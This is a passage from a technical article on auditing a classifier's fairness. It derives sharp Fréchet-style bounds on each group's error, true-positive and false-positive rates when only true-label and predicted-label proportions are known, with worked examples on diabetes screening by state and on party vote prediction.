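# Estimating a classifier's error in each group from true-label and predicted-label proportions alone

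## The known proportions, the unknown confusion matrices and the error formula

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program, that gives each person one label from a fixed list, such as "at risk" or "not at risk" of a disease. To find out how often a classifier is wrong, an auditor normally checks its predictions for a sample of people whose true labels are on record. Doing this separately for each race, sex or region also shows whether the classifier is wrong more often for some groups than for others. But there may be no such sample, or the classifier's owner may keep the individual predictions private. The auditor may then know only what percentage of each group truly has a label and what percentage received that label from the classifier.

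Ecological inference is reasoning from group totals to the behaviour of individuals. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) describes the problem as estimating conditional means (how often people of one kind do something) from marginal means alone (how many people are of that kind, and how many people do it). Social scientists have known since a 1950 paper by Robinson that a pattern among totals need not hold among individuals. The mistake of assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

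Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020) posed the problem for classifiers in *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*. They knew of no earlier attempt to estimate the properties of an existing classifier from aggregate statistics alone. Their example is a US health insurer that uses an unpublished method to decide who is at risk for diabetes, perhaps to offer screening. The public can learn how many people the insurer marks as "at risk" in each state and how common diabetes is there, but nobody outside the company has individual records that show both whether a person was marked and whether that person has diabetes.

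Official diabetes rates are easy to find. KFF's *Adults Who Report Ever Being Told by a Doctor that They Have Diabetes*, a table from a health policy organisation, puts the 2024 rate at 15.1% in Alabama, 8.4% in Colorado and 12.5% nationally. These figures rely on what people report, as do state estimates from the CDC, the US public health agency, which uses a survey of adults called the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. If the insurer marks 15.1% of its Alabama members as at risk, the match with the official rate doesn't show that it marked the right people. It could have missed every member with diabetes and marked an equal number of healthy members instead.

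This is less than auditors usually mean by aggregate access. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what auditors can do with different kinds of data, considers releasing confusion matrices (tables of right and wrong predictions) with random noise added for privacy. It judges these noisy matrices, which the insurer's auditor does not have, suitable for a first public diagnosis but no replacement for individual-level data.

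### Notation

A group is the set of people who share one value of a protected attribute, such as race, sex or state of residence. An auditor who cares about several attributes can treat each combination of values as a group. Four symbols describe group g.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Known to the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_g | weight | the group's share of the whole population | yes |
| π_g | true-label proportions | the share of the group that truly has each label | yes |
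| p_g | predicted-label proportions | the share of the group to which the classifier gives each label | yes |
| A_g | confusion matrix | the probability of each predicted label, given each true label | no |

The rows of group g's confusion matrix A_g are true labels, and the columns are predicted labels. Of the people in group g with true label y, the classifier gives a fraction A_g(y, z) the label z. Each row sums to 1 because everyone receives a label. The diagonal entries, where y = z, are the fractions classified correctly.

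With two labels, positive and negative, each set of proportions reduces to one number and each group's confusion matrix to two. The base rate, π_g, is the share of group g that is truly positive, and p_g is the share predicted positive. The true positive rate, TPR_g, is the share of the group's truly positive members whom the classifier predicts positive, and the false positive rate, FPR_g, is the share of its truly negative members whom the classifier predicts positive. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020) use "true positive rate" differently, to mean the base rate π_g.

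### The constraint

The published proportions and the hidden matrix are connected by simple counting. Take everyone in group g to whom the classifier gives label z. These people may have any true label. Those with true label y make up a share π_g(y) of the group, and a fraction A_g(y, z) of them receive z. Adding up over all true labels gives

p_g(z) = Σ_y π_g(y) · A_g(y, z).

There is one such equation for each predicted label, and in matrix form they become a single line:

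**A_gᵀ π_g = p_g**

The superscript T means that rows and columns change places. With two labels the constraint is

p_g = π_g · TPR_g + (1 − π_g) · FPR_g.

If, for instance, 15% of a state's members have diabetes and the insurer marks 60% of the diabetics and 10% of everyone else, it marks 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 17.5% of all members. The auditor has to work backward, knowing the 15% and 17.5% but not the 60% or 10%.

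The derivation does not depend on whether the classifier is a neural network, a doctor's rule of thumb or a lottery. As Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025) write in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers*, the relation holds "by definition". It can fail only if the proportions are wrong or describe different populations, as when official rates cover all adults in a state but the insurer's members are healthier than the state average.

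### The error formula

The error of a classifier is the share of the whole population that receives a wrong label. Within group g, people with true label y make up π_g(y) of the group, and the classifier is right about a fraction A_g(y, y) of them. The share of the group with a correct prediction is therefore the sum of π_g(y) · A_g(y, y) over all labels, or π_g · diag(A_g), where diag(A_g) is the list of diagonal entries and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". Weighting the groups by size and subtracting from 1 gives the formula in Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*:

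**error = 1 − Σ_g w_g · (π_g · diag(A_g))**

With two labels, the overall error is the sum over groups of w_g · [π_g · (1 − TPR_g) + (1 − π_g) · FPR_g]. The first term in the brackets is the share of group g made up of positives the classifier missed, and the second is the share made up of negatives it wrongly labelled positive.

The error formula uses only the diagonal entries of the confusion matrix because it counts every mistake equally. A person with a heart attack counts as one error whether the classifier labels them as having a stroke or an anxiety attack. The off-diagonal entries record which wrong label people received, so moving people from one wrong label to another changes these entries but not the error. It also changes the predicted-label proportions, so the off-diagonal entries still matter to an auditor trying to work out the diagonal from the constraint.

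The weights and base rates in the formula are known because each concerns a single fact about a person, either where someone lives or whether a resident of that state has diabetes. Separate agencies can count these facts and publish the totals. A diagonal entry concerns two facts about the same person, the true label and the predicted one, so it cannot be calculated from two tables that count the facts separately. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, describe the same problem in election research. US researchers know from the census what fraction of a precinct's voting-age population is black, and from election returns what fraction voted, but they cannot link the two sets of records, so they do not observe what fraction of black residents voted. Their equation for turnout becomes the two-label constraint above when the true label replaces race and a positive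 prediction replaces voting.

### Counting the unknowns

How much is missing? A confusion matrix for k labels has k² entries. Since each row sums to 1, the last entry in a row follows from the others, and k(k − 1) free numbers remain. The constraint supplies k equations, but one of them is redundant: once the equations hold for all labels but one, the last must hold too, because both sides add up to 1 over all labels. So k − 1 useful equations remain, and

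k(k − 1) − (k − 1) = (k − 1)²

numbers per group stay free. Mathematicians reach the same count from the study of tables with fixed row and column sums. *Geometric Combinatorics of Transportation Polytopes and the Behavior of the Simplex Method* (2010) gives the dimension of the set of all such tables, with p rows and q columns, as (p − 1)(q − 1).

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of labels. Two labels leave one unknown per group, three leave four, and ten leave 81. An audit of the 50 US states therefore has 50 unknowns with two labels and 200 with three. More groups bring more published numbers, but each group also adds its own unknowns, and the constraint for Alabama doesn't restrict the classifier's behaviour in Colorado. The auditor can use one group to learn about another only by making an assumption that connects them.

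With two labels, we can write the unknown as t_g, the joint positive share, meaning the fraction of group g that is both truly positive and predicted positive. The whole group then fits in a two-by-two table.

| Group g | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | t_g | π_g − t_g | π_g |
| **Truly negative** | p_g − t_g | 1 − π_g − p_g + t_g | 1 − π_g |
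| **Total** | p_g | 1 − p_g | 1 |

The auditor knows the margins, which are the totals on the right and along the bottom. The four cells inside are unknown, but any one of them fixes the other three. Both error rates follow from t_g:

TPR_g = t_g / π_g and FPR_g = (p_g − t_g) / (1 − π_g).

Wakefield (2004), in *Ecological inference for 2 × 2 tables*, attributes the basic difficulty of ecological inference to each table having two unobserved fractions of interest and only one response from which to learn them. An exception arises when everyone in a group truly has the same label. If all are positive, p_g is the true positive rate, and the false positive rate is undefined and does not affect the error.

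The table also gives the error in a convenient form. The false negatives are π_g − t_g and the false positives are p_g − t_g, so the error within the group is

π_g + p_g − 2t_g.

Each extra percentage point in t_g lowers the error by two points because, with the number of positive predictions fixed, each additional true positive means one fewer false negative and one fewer false positive. The false positives minus the false negatives equal p_g − π_g, which does not depend on t_g. The auditor therefore knows exactly how much one type of mistake outnumbers the other, but not how many mistakes there are.

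### Two groups, Left and Right

*Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026), the longer journal version of the 2020 paper, illustrates this with a small example in which the population consists of two regions of equal size.

| Group | Weight | Truly positive | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 50% | 70% | 70% |

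Of 100 people in Left, 30 are truly positive and the classifier marks 50 as positive. False positives therefore outnumber false negatives by exactly 20, so there are at least 20 false positives. One classifier that fits these totals finds all 30 positives and wrongly marks another 20 people. Another tosses a fair coin for each person, regardless of condition, and also marks 50 people on average.

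| Left, per 100 people | Finds every positive | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, predicted positive | 30 | 15 |
| Truly positive, predicted negative | 0 | 15 |
| Truly negative, predicted positive | 20 | 35 |
| Truly negative, predicted negative | 50 | 35 |
| *Total truly positive* | *30* | *30* |
| *Total predicted positive* | *50* | *50* |
| True positive rate | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 28.6% | 50% |
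| Wrong predictions | 20 | 50 |

The auditor sees only the published figures in the italic rows, which are identical for a useful screening tool and a coin toss.

The classifier's error is not necessarily lower in Right, even though it marks exactly as many people positive there as are truly positive. This match establishes only that false positives and false negatives are equal in number. Both may be zero, or the classifier may find 50 of the 70 positives in every 100 people, miss the other 20 and wrongly mark 20 negatives, for an error on 40 people in 100.

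Putting the numbers for both groups into the error formula gives

error = ½(0.8 − 2t_L) + ½(1.4 − 2t_R) = 1.1 − t_L − t_R.

The 1.1 includes everything the auditor knows. If Right has the 50 correct positives just described, the total error is 30% when Left's classifier finds every positive and 45% when it assigns labels by coin toss. No cell in a table can be negative, which limits the possible values of t_L and t_R and therefore the error.

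### Equalized odds

The auditor also wants to know whether the classifier treats the groups alike. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same true label. With two labels, this means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. For any number of labels, Sabato and colleagues require every group to have the same confusion matrix, including the off-diagonal entries. They rejected the weaker condition that only the diagonals agree because it would treat all wrong predictions as equivalent. For example, it may matter a good deal to a patient which wrong diagnosis they receive.

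Equalized odds differs from demographic parity, which requires the classifier to give each label equally often in every group. An auditor can check demographic parity from the published figures. The classifier fails because it gives the label to 50% of Left and 70% of Right. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity whenever the base rates differ, as they do here, so Hardt and colleagues consider demographic parity a poor test.

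Equalized odds is the better criterion, but it requires more data. Hardt and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of group, true label and prediction is known. With two groups and two labels, this distribution has eight cells that sum to 1, so seven numbers determine it. The auditor of Left and Right has five of them (one weight, two base rates and two predicted-positive shares) but lacks t_L and t_R. Some values of these two give the groups very different error rates, and exactly one pair of values satisfies equalized odds.

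## Bounding the error rates in each group and overall

Without assuming anything about the classifier, an auditor can still bound t_g, the share of group g that is both truly positive and predicted positive. In Right, 70 of every 100 people are truly positive, and the classifier predicts positive for 70. Only 30 are truly negative, so at least 40 of the 70 predicted positive must be truly positive, and all 70 may be. In Left, 30 of every 100 people are truly positive and the classifier predicts positive for 50, so anywhere from 0 to 30 people can be both truly positive and predicted positive.

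### The range of the joint positive share

The general rule comes from the group's two-by-two table. None of the four cells can be negative, so each gives one limit on t_g.

| Cell | Share of the group | Limit on t_g |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, predicted positive | t_g | t_g ≥ 0 |
| Truly positive, predicted negative | π_g − t_g | t_g ≤ π_g |
| Truly negative, predicted positive | p_g − t_g | t_g ≤ p_g |
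| Truly negative, predicted negative | 1 − π_g − p_g + t_g | t_g ≥ π_g + p_g − 1 |

Together the four limits give

**max(0, π_g + p_g − 1) ≤ t_g ≤ min(π_g, p_g)**

These bounds are sharp, so tightening them requires more information. For any t_g in the range, a classifier that gives the positive label to a randomly chosen fraction t_g / π_g of the true positives and (p_g − t_g) / (1 − π_g) of the true negatives produces that value and the published totals. The identified set, meaning all the values consistent with the data, is therefore the whole interval.

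These two limits are called the Fréchet inequalities or the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They limit the probability that two events both happen when only the probability of each is known. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace them back to Charles Stanhope, who wrote on logic in the early 1800s and designed a machine with sliding panels that computed both limits. In one of the examples for the machine, three fifths of a set of pictures hang on the north side of a room and four fifths are portraits, so at least two fifths must be portraits on the north side. George Boole published a proof in 1854 and credited the lower limit to Augustus De Morgan. According to Mueller and Pearl, Maurice Fréchet showed in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) that the limits are the narrowest possible when only the separate probabilities are known.

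Whitt (1976), in *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals*, credits Hoeffding (1940) and Fréchet (1951) with introducing the joint distributions that have the lowest and highest correlation for given totals. For a classifier, the correlation between true and predicted labels is highest when t_g is at the top of its range and lowest when t_g is at the bottom.

Social scientists call the same calculation the method of bounds and credit it to a 1953 article by Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis. *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces the article's example, which covers 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these women, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. At least 6,073 of the domestic workers must have been white, because there were only 27,601 nonwhite women, and at most all 33,674 were. So between 1.6% and 8.8% of the 382,252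 white women worked in domestic service. For nonwhite women, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

In an audit, the true and false positive rates take the place of these two rates. In the Chicago example, the number of domestic workers in each group is uncertain by the same 27,601 women. The range is much wider for nonwhite women because 27,601 is all of the nonwhite women in the data but only about 7% of the white women.

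### The range of error within a group

The error within group g is π_g + p_g − 2t_g, so the largest possible t_g gives the smallest error. Setting t_g to the smaller of π_g and p_g leaves the difference between them. The smallest possible t_g gives the largest error. This is π_g + p_g when t_g can be zero, and 2 − π_g − p_g when the two proportions are so large that they must overlap. Hence

**|π_g − p_g| ≤ error in group g ≤ min(π_g + p_g, 2 − π_g − p_g)**

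Every value in between is possible as well, because the error changes steadily with t_g.

Left's error lies between 20% and 80%. A classifier that finds every positive reaches the minimum, and one that misses all 30 positives in every 100 people and marks 50 negatives as positive reaches the maximum. Right's error lies between 0% and 60%. The classifier may be perfect there, or it may mark all 30 negatives but only 40 of the 70 positives as positive, which makes 30 mistakes of each type. Because the two ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which region has the higher error.

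The same two extremes apply if one type of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a missed case of diabetes is five times as bad as an unnecessary screening. The weighted error per person is then 5(π_g − t_g) + (p_g − t_g), which still falls as t_g rises. The auditor can find its smallest and largest values by substituting the largest and smallest t_g.

### The direction of the mistakes

Since false positives minus false negatives always equal p_g − π_g, the more common type of mistake exceeds the less common one by |p_g − π_g|. Adding the two types together gives

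error in group g = |p_g − π_g| + 2 × (the less common type of mistake).

A group's error equals its lower bound only if all the mistakes in that group are of the same type. In Left, this means the classifier misses none of the 30 people who are truly positive. If it misses 5 of them, it must wrongly mark 25 people as positive instead of 20 to reach its total of 50, and the error rises from 20% to 30%.

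Most classifiers produce both false positives and false negatives. Many score each person and mark everyone above a cutoff, which leads to both types of mistake if some people with the condition score below the cutoff and some without it score above. In that case, |π_g − p_g| understates the error rate by twice the rate of the less common mistake. The lower bound can also be zero for a classifier with no skill. For example, an insurer that knows the official diabetes rate in each state could mark the matching number of members by lottery and have a lower bound of zero in every state.

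*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about medical treatments. A randomized trial shows how many patients do well with a treatment and how many do well without it, but not how many patients the treatment harms. The Fréchet–Hoeffding lower bound on that number is exact only if the treatment harms nobody or helps nobody, conditions the paper considers extreme. The upper bound is exact only if no patient would do well either way or no patient would do badly either way. Similarly, a classifier has the maximum error possible for its true-label and predicted-label proportions only if it makes no correct positive predictions or no correct negative ones.

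Mueller and Pearl give a marketing example in which the balance is known but the total is not. In their experiment, 20% of customers buy after seeing one advertisement and 45% after seeing a second, a net gain of 25 percentage points. Yet the share of customers who would buy only after seeing the second advertisement may be anywhere from 25% to 45%, because it may also put off some people who would have bought after seeing the first.

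### The ranges of the true and false positive rates

Dividing the bounds on t_g by π_g gives the range of the true positive rate:

max(0, (π_g + p_g − 1) / π_g) ≤ TPR_g ≤ min(1, p_g / π_g)

The false positive rate is (p_g − t_g) / (1 − π_g), so its smallest value comes from the largest t_g:

max(0, (p_g − π_g) / (1 − π_g)) ≤ FPR_g ≤ min(1, p_g / (1 − π_g))

In their 2026 paper, Sabato and Yom-Tov derive the same interval for the false positive rate and use it to limit the values their algorithm has to search. The results for the two regions are as follows.

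| Quantity | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive and predicted positive (t_g) | 0% to 30% | 40% to 70% |
| Error | 20% to 80% | 0% to 60% |
| True positive rate | 0% to 100% | 57.1% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 28.6% to 71.4% | 0% to 100% |

The totals imply that the classifier's false positive rate is at least 28.6% in Left and that its true positive rate is at least 57.1% in Right. They don't constrain the true positive rate in Left or the false positive rate in Right.

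Not every true positive rate in the table can be combined with every false positive rate. The classifier marks 50 of every 100 people in Left as positive, so each additional true positive means one fewer false positive. Three more true positives per 100 people raise the true positive rate by 10 percentage points and lower the false positive rate by 4.3 points. The possible pairs therefore form a straight line, from a true positive rate of 0% with a false positive rate of 71.4% to a true positive rate of 100% with a false positive rate of 28.6%. A true positive rate of 100% with a false positive rate of 71.4% would require the classifier to mark 80 people in every 100.

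If the classifier's predictions don't depend on people's true labels, it marks the same fraction of positives and negatives, so both rates equal p_g. This point is always on the line, whatever the published proportions are. The auditor can therefore never show from these proportions alone that a classifier does better than a lottery. A lottery that marked the same fraction of each group as the classifier does would be wrong about 50% of people in Left and 42% in Right, and both figures lie well inside the bounds.

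*Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. Without further restrictions, it is never possible to tell from totals whether a personal characteristic goes with a higher or lower average outcome, because everyone in each group might have the same average. Moon also computed bounds on gaps in pass rates for standardized exams in Rhode Island, using each school district's pass rate and separate totals for its students' characteristics. The bounds were very wide. Moon had less information than the classifier's auditor, since the data did not show how many students had each combination of characteristics.

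### The total error

The overall error is the weighted sum of the group errors, and its bounds are the weighted sums of the group bounds:

**Σ_g w_g |π_g − p_g| ≤ total error ≤ Σ_g w_g min(π_g + p_g, 2 − π_g − p_g)**

Since one group's totals do not restrict t_g in another, a single classifier can have the lowest possible error in every group at once, or the highest. Cho and Manski make the same point about voting, where the possible rates for a whole district consist of every combination of the possible rates in its precincts. If the auditor added an assumption linking the groups, such as equal error rates, the sum would no longer give a sharp bound.

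Left and Right have equal weights, so the minimum overall error rate is ½ × 20% + ½ × 0% = 10% and the maximum is ½ × 80% + ½ × 60% = 70%. Sabato and Yom-Tov show that only one pair of confusion matrices gives the 10% minimum. In that pair, the classifier makes no errors in Right, and in Left it finds every positive but also labels two sevenths of the negatives as positive.

The auditor should compute the bounds group by group before adding them up. Pooling the two regions gives a base rate of 50% and a predicted-positive share of 60%. From these figures alone, the error could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Keeping the regions separate lowers the maximum to 70%.

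Pooling groups can also make the minimum error look smaller than it is. The official diabetes rates are 15.1% in Alabama and 8.4% in Colorado. Suppose an insurer has equally many members in each state, with diabetes at these rates, and predicts diabetes for 10.1% of its Alabama members and 13.4% of its Colorado members. Overall, it predicts diabetes for 11.75% of members, which equals the share who have it, so the pooled minimum error is zero. But the insurer predicts diabetes for too few members in Alabama and too many in Colorado, by 5 percentage points in each state, so at least 5% of its predictions are wrong. Splitting a population into smaller groups never widens the bounds on total error, and it narrows them whenever such differences cancel out in the pooled figures.

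*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) uses Fréchet bounds in a related way, to evaluate classifiers without true labels. It relies instead on weak labels, which are imperfect but easy to obtain. It assumes that one knows how the weak labels relate to the true labels and how they relate to the data the classifier uses, but never observes all three together. The weak labels play the role that groups play here. If they fully determine the true label, the upper and lower bounds are equal and the classifier's performance is known exactly. The same would be true for an auditor if each group contained only positives or only negatives.

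### More than two labels

With more than two labels, let t_g(y, z) be the share of the group with true label y and predicted label z. In a table of these shares, the rows add up to the true-label proportions and the columns to the predicted-label proportions. The error is 1 minus the diagonal total, and its bounds are

**minimum error in group g = ½ Σ_y |π_g(y) − p_g(y)|**

**maximum error in group g = 1 − max(0, the largest value of π_g(y) + p_g(y) − 1 over all labels y)**

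*Proof of the minimum.* The share of people in group g correctly given label y cannot exceed the share who truly have it, π_g(y), or the share who receive it, p_g(y), so each diagonal cell is at most min(π_g(y), p_g(y)). The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the absolute difference between them. Since each set of proportions adds up to 1, the diagonal total is at most 1 − ½ Σ_y |π_g(y) − p_g(y)|. The error is 1 minus the diagonal total, so it is at least ½ Σ_y |π_g(y) − p_g(y)|.

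Setting every diagonal cell to its maximum gives a classifier with exactly this error. Some labels then have people left without a prediction, and others have predictions left to assign. No label has both, and the two leftover totals are equal, so any way of matching the remaining people and predictions completes the table without adding to the diagonal.

*Proof of the maximum.* If we treat label y as positive and all other labels as negative, the two-label bound shows that the diagonal cell for y is at least π_g(y) + p_g(y) − 1. The diagonal total is at least the largest of these bounds, and it cannot be negative.

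We still need to show that some classifier has a diagonal total this small. Suppose a table has the smallest possible diagonal total and that total is above zero. If it included correct predictions for two different labels, we could take one correctly predicted person from each and exchange their predictions. The published proportions would stay the same, but both people would now have wrong predictions, so the diagonal total would be smaller, which is impossible. The correct predictions must therefore all be for a single label, y.

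Suppose that someone in the group neither has label y nor receives it. Swapping this person's prediction with that of someone correctly labelled y would again leave one fewer correct prediction. So everyone in the group has label y, receives it, or both. Adding the two proportions counts the people correctly labelled y twice and everyone else once, so π_g(y) + p_g(y) = 1 + t_g(y, y). The diagonal total is then π_g(y) + p_g(y) − 1, as required.

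With two labels, both formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

In a hypothetical example with three labels, a polling firm predicts which of three parties each voter in a region will choose. The election results and the firm's published totals are as follows.

| Party | True share, π(y) | Predicted share, p(y) | Absolute difference | π(y) + p(y) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
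| B | 30% | 10% | 20% | −60% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10% | −50% |

The differences add up to 40%, so at least 20% of the predictions are wrong. The largest number in the last column is 10%, so at most 90% are wrong. The next table shows the only way to reach each extreme, per 100 voters. Each cell gives the best case before the slash and the worst case after it.

| Best case / worst case | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
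|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voted A** | 50 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 50 |
| **Voted B** | 10 / 30 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 30 |
| **Voted C** | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

For each party, the auditor also knows the share of voters wrongly assigned to it minus the share who belong to it but were missed. This difference is p(y) − π(y). For party B it is −20 in every 100 voters, so in the best case the firm misses 20 of B's voters and wrongly assigns nobody to B. As with two labels, the error equals its minimum only if no label is both wrongly assigned to some voters and missed for others.

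The maximum error is below 100% only if some label has π_g(y) + p_g(y) greater than 1. At most one label can, because these sums total 2 across all labels. For example, if ten diagnoses are equally common and a classifier predicts each equally often, it could be wrong about everyone. The minimum error is above zero whenever the two sets of proportions differ.

Finding the possible values of the whole confusion matrix is harder than bounding the error. Cho and Manski note that Duncan and Davis dealt only with two-by-two tables and that Philip Cross and Manski gave the first general treatment in 2002. Each cell t_g(y, z) lies between max(0, π_g(y) + p_g(z) − 1) and min(π_g(y), p_g(z)), but the cells share rows and columns, so they can't all take their extreme values together. If some wrong labels are more harmful than others, the auditor can find the range of total harm by linear programming,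 a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under such constraints.

### When the bounds are informative

With two labels, subtracting the minimum error from the maximum shows how much remains unknown:

width of the error range = 2 × min(π_g, 1 − π_g, p_g, 1 − p_g)

The range is narrow when either the proportion of people who have the positive label or the proportion the classifier gives it to is close to 0 or 1. Mueller and Pearl's plots show the same pattern. The gap between the limits vanishes when either probability is near 0 or 1 and is widest when both are one half. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) likewise warns that the bounds may be loose for probabilities around 0.5. The table applies the formulas to some possible groups.

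| Truly positive | Predicted positive | Error | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 15.1% | 15.1% | 0% to 30.2% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 17.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% to 4% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 2.0% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% to 15% | 89.5% to 94.7% | 0% to 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% to 70% | 0% to 100% | 55.6% to 66.7% |
| 60% | 10% | 50% to 70% | 0% to 16.7% | 0% to 25% |

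When the true-label and predicted-label proportions are both 50%, the classifier's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If an insurer labels 15.1% of its Alabama members as diabetic, matching the state's diabetes rate, its error rate among them is at most 30.2%.

A narrow range for the error rate can be misleading when a condition is rare. If 2% of people have a disease and the classifier marks 2%, it is wrong about at most 4% of people. Marking 2% of people at random would give an expected error of 3.92%, which is almost the maximum. The bound is low because the disease is rare, and it does not show that the classifier finds anyone who is ill. An auditor concerned with missed diagnoses should look at the range of the true positive rate, which is still 0% to 100%.

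The method of bounds often gives a wide interval and may reveal little about the quantity of interest, according to Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) in *Monotone Ecological Inference*. Cho and Manski agree that tight bounds on every unknown are rare, but they recommend computing the bounds anyway. People who disagree about which further assumptions are reasonable can still agree on the bounds, and the width of the bounds shows how much any more precise estimate depends on those assumptions.

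The bounds are most useful to an auditor when the two published proportions are far apart. If 10% of a group has a condition and the classifier marks 60%, at least half of its predictions for that group are wrong, and it wrongly marks more than 55% of the healthy people. If 60% have the condition and it marks 10%, it misses at least five in six of the people who have it. These minimums hold for every classifier with the same two proportions, so the classifier's owner can dispute them only by showing that the published proportions are inaccurate.

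## Comparing error rates between groups

Once an auditor has a range for each group, the natural next step is to ask which group the classifier serves worse. Because t_g varies independently in each group, one group may be at the bottom of its range while the other is at the top. Suppose a rate lies between min₁ and max₁ in group 1 and between min₂ and max₂ in group 2. Then

**min₁ − max₂ ≤ rate in group 1 − rate in group 2 ≤ max₁ − min₂**

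These bounds are sharp for the same reason. The range for the gap is as wide as the two groups' ranges combined, so the auditor can never know the gap more precisely than the rate in either group.

| Quantity | Left | Right | Left minus Right, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 20% to 80% | 0% to 60% | −40 to +80 |
| True positive rate | 0% to 100% | 57.1% to 100% | −100 to +42.9 |
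| False positive rate | 28.6% to 71.4% | 0% to 100% | −71.4 to +71.4 |

Two scenarios produce all six extremes. People in Left fare better on all three measures if t_g is as large as possible in Left and as small as possible in Right, and worse on all three if the reverse is true.

### When the sign of a gap is certain

The auditor can say which group has the higher rate only when the two ranges do not overlap. Substituting the bounds for single groups gives three conditions:

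- Group 1 certainly has the lower true positive rate if p₁ / π₁ < (π₂ + p₂ − 1) / π₂.
- Group 1 certainly has the higher false positive rate if (p₁ − π₁) / (1 − π₁) > p₂ / (1 − π₂).
- Group 1 certainly has the higher error if |π₁ − p₁| > min(π₂ + p₂, 2 − π₂ − p₂).

Suppose 50% of group 1 is truly positive, but the classifier predicts positive for only 20%. It can then find at most 40% of the group's positives. If both proportions are 70% in group 2, it must find at least 57.1% of that group's positives, so group 1's true positive rate is at least 17.1 percentage points lower. The possible error rates still overlap, ranging from 30% to 70% in group 1 and from 0% to 60% in group 2. Group 2 could therefore have a higher overall error rate even though the classifier finds a larger share of its positives.

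When positive labels are rare, the two proportions can show that one group has a higher false positive rate than another. If 10% of a group is truly positive and the classifier marks 40% as positive, its false positive rate is at least 33.3%. In a group where both proportions are 10%, the false positive rate is at most 11.1%. The first group also has a higher overall error rate, between 30% and 50%, compared with between 0% and 20% in the second. But the true positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100% in both groups.

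That last limitation is general, because the condition for true positive rates can hold only if π₂ + p₂ is more than 1. If a disease affects 15% of group 2, the classifier would have to mark more than 85% of the group as positive. An auditor of a diabetes classifier therefore has almost no chance of showing from the proportions that the classifier misses a larger share of diabetics in one state than in another. It is more feasible to show that the classifier wrongly marks a larger share of healthy people, provided that in one of the states it marks more people than have the disease.

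Real proportions often do not settle even the sign of a gap. Sabato and Yom-Tov give figures for a classifier that predicts which US adults earn more than $50,000. In their data, 10.88% of women and 29.98% of men earn that much, and the classifier predicts it for 11.20% of women and 35.11% of men. These proportions put the false positive rate between 0.4% and 12.6% for women and between 7.3% and 50.1% for men. The rate is probably higher for men, but the ranges overlap, so the proportions do not prove it. Sabato and Yom-Tov list five other sets of proportions, for predictions of income or reoffending, and the three conditions do not settle the sign of any gap in those either.

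In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), Kallus, Mao and Zhou studied a related problem in which the auditor has individual predictions and outcomes but does not know each person's race. They too compute the exact range of possible gaps. If the range excludes zero, a disparity exists, even if its size is unknown. When the range is wide, they regard any single estimate as spurious.

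### Comparing predicted with true proportions

A smaller gap between p_g and π_g does not show that the classifier works better in that group, so comparing the two directly cannot replace the ranges. For example, suppose 40% of people in both group A and group B are truly positive, and the classifier predicts positive for 40% of A and 30% of B. The proportions match only in A, but the classifier could still be less accurate there. The following outcomes fit these figures.

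| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, predicted positive | 20 | 30 |
| Truly positive, predicted negative | 20 | 10 |
| Truly negative, predicted positive | 20 | 0 |
| Truly negative, predicted negative | 40 | 60 |
| **Wrong predictions** | **40** | **10** |

The classifier is wrong four times as often in A as in B. It also finds a smaller share of A's positives (50% against 75%) and wrongly marks a larger share of its negatives (33.3% against 0%). In A, the 20 false alarms offset the 20 misses in the total number of predicted positives, but B has no false alarms to offset its 10 misses.

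The opposite ranking fits the proportions equally well. A's error can be anywhere from 0% to 80% and B's from 10% to 70%, so either group's error could exceed the other's by as much as 70 points. The closer match between predicted and true proportions in A lowers only its minimum possible error.

It is also a mistake to assume that a classifier must miss a larger share of the positives in a group where it predicts too few. Among the hypothetical insurer's Alabama members, 15.1% have diabetes and the insurer predicts it for 10.1%. In Colorado, 8.4% have it and the insurer predicts it for 13.4%. If all its positive predictions in Alabama are correct, the insurer misses 33% of the diabetics there. In Colorado it may miss half of them and wrongly predict diabetes for people who don't have it.

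### Robinson's correlations

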